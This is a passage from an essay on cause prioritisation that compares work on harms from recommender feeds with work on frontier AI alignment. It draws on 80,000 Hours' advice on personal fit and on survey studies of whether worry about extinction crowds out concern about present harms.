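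Personal fit can outweigh a large difference between problems. 80,000 Hours gives it up to four points, equivalent to a hundredfold difference in impact, and says that the best people in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the median. Shah thought that fit would rarely favour working on feeds, since the skills needed to align recommenders are also useful in some kinds of AGI alignment research. That is true of most machine-learning engineers, but less true of a child psychiatrist, a lawyer who knows the Digital Services Act, or a manager with authority over a platform's ranking. For them, an excellent opportunity to improve feeds could easily be worth more than an ordinary job in AI safety. Fit matters much less to donors, who contribute money rather than skills.

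A large group also has reason to divide its effort. 80,000 Hours advises people who coordinate with others to consider how the group should divide its work across problems and where each person has an advantage over the others. If 1,000 people already work on frontier alignment and 100 on feeds, the next person best suited to feeds could reasonably work on them, even if most people should still work on frontier alignment.

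### Whether concern about one risk crowds out the other

People who work on present harms often complain that talk of extinction distracts the public from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people. Those who saw apocalyptic warnings remained just as concerned about present threats such as bias, misinformation and job losses. People in general considered these threats more pressing than the apocalyptic ones. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich press release that public debate need not be "either-or". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, arguing that people who worry about one danger from AI generally worry more about others.

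These survey experiments are good evidence about opinion, but money and working time are limited in a way that worry is not. Someone can fear both recommender systems and frontier models but has only one career. A legislature may also have time for only one AI bill in a session, and the experiments cannot show which bill it would drop.

Causes compete less for money when the total is growing. Coefficient Giving says it is significantly increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare in 2026, as well as those for AI safety. A funder with a fixed budget can't increase grants for every cause, and even at a funder with a growing budget, work on feeds could lose out if staff lack the time to assess proposals.

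Attention to present harms might even help with larger risks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to grasp exponential growth. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the subject is closer to people's own lives, such as jobs, relationships and mental health. Some of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have an interest in finding messages that work. Greater concern about AI's effect on teenagers could build support for regulating frontier models, or it could lead only to laws about screen time.
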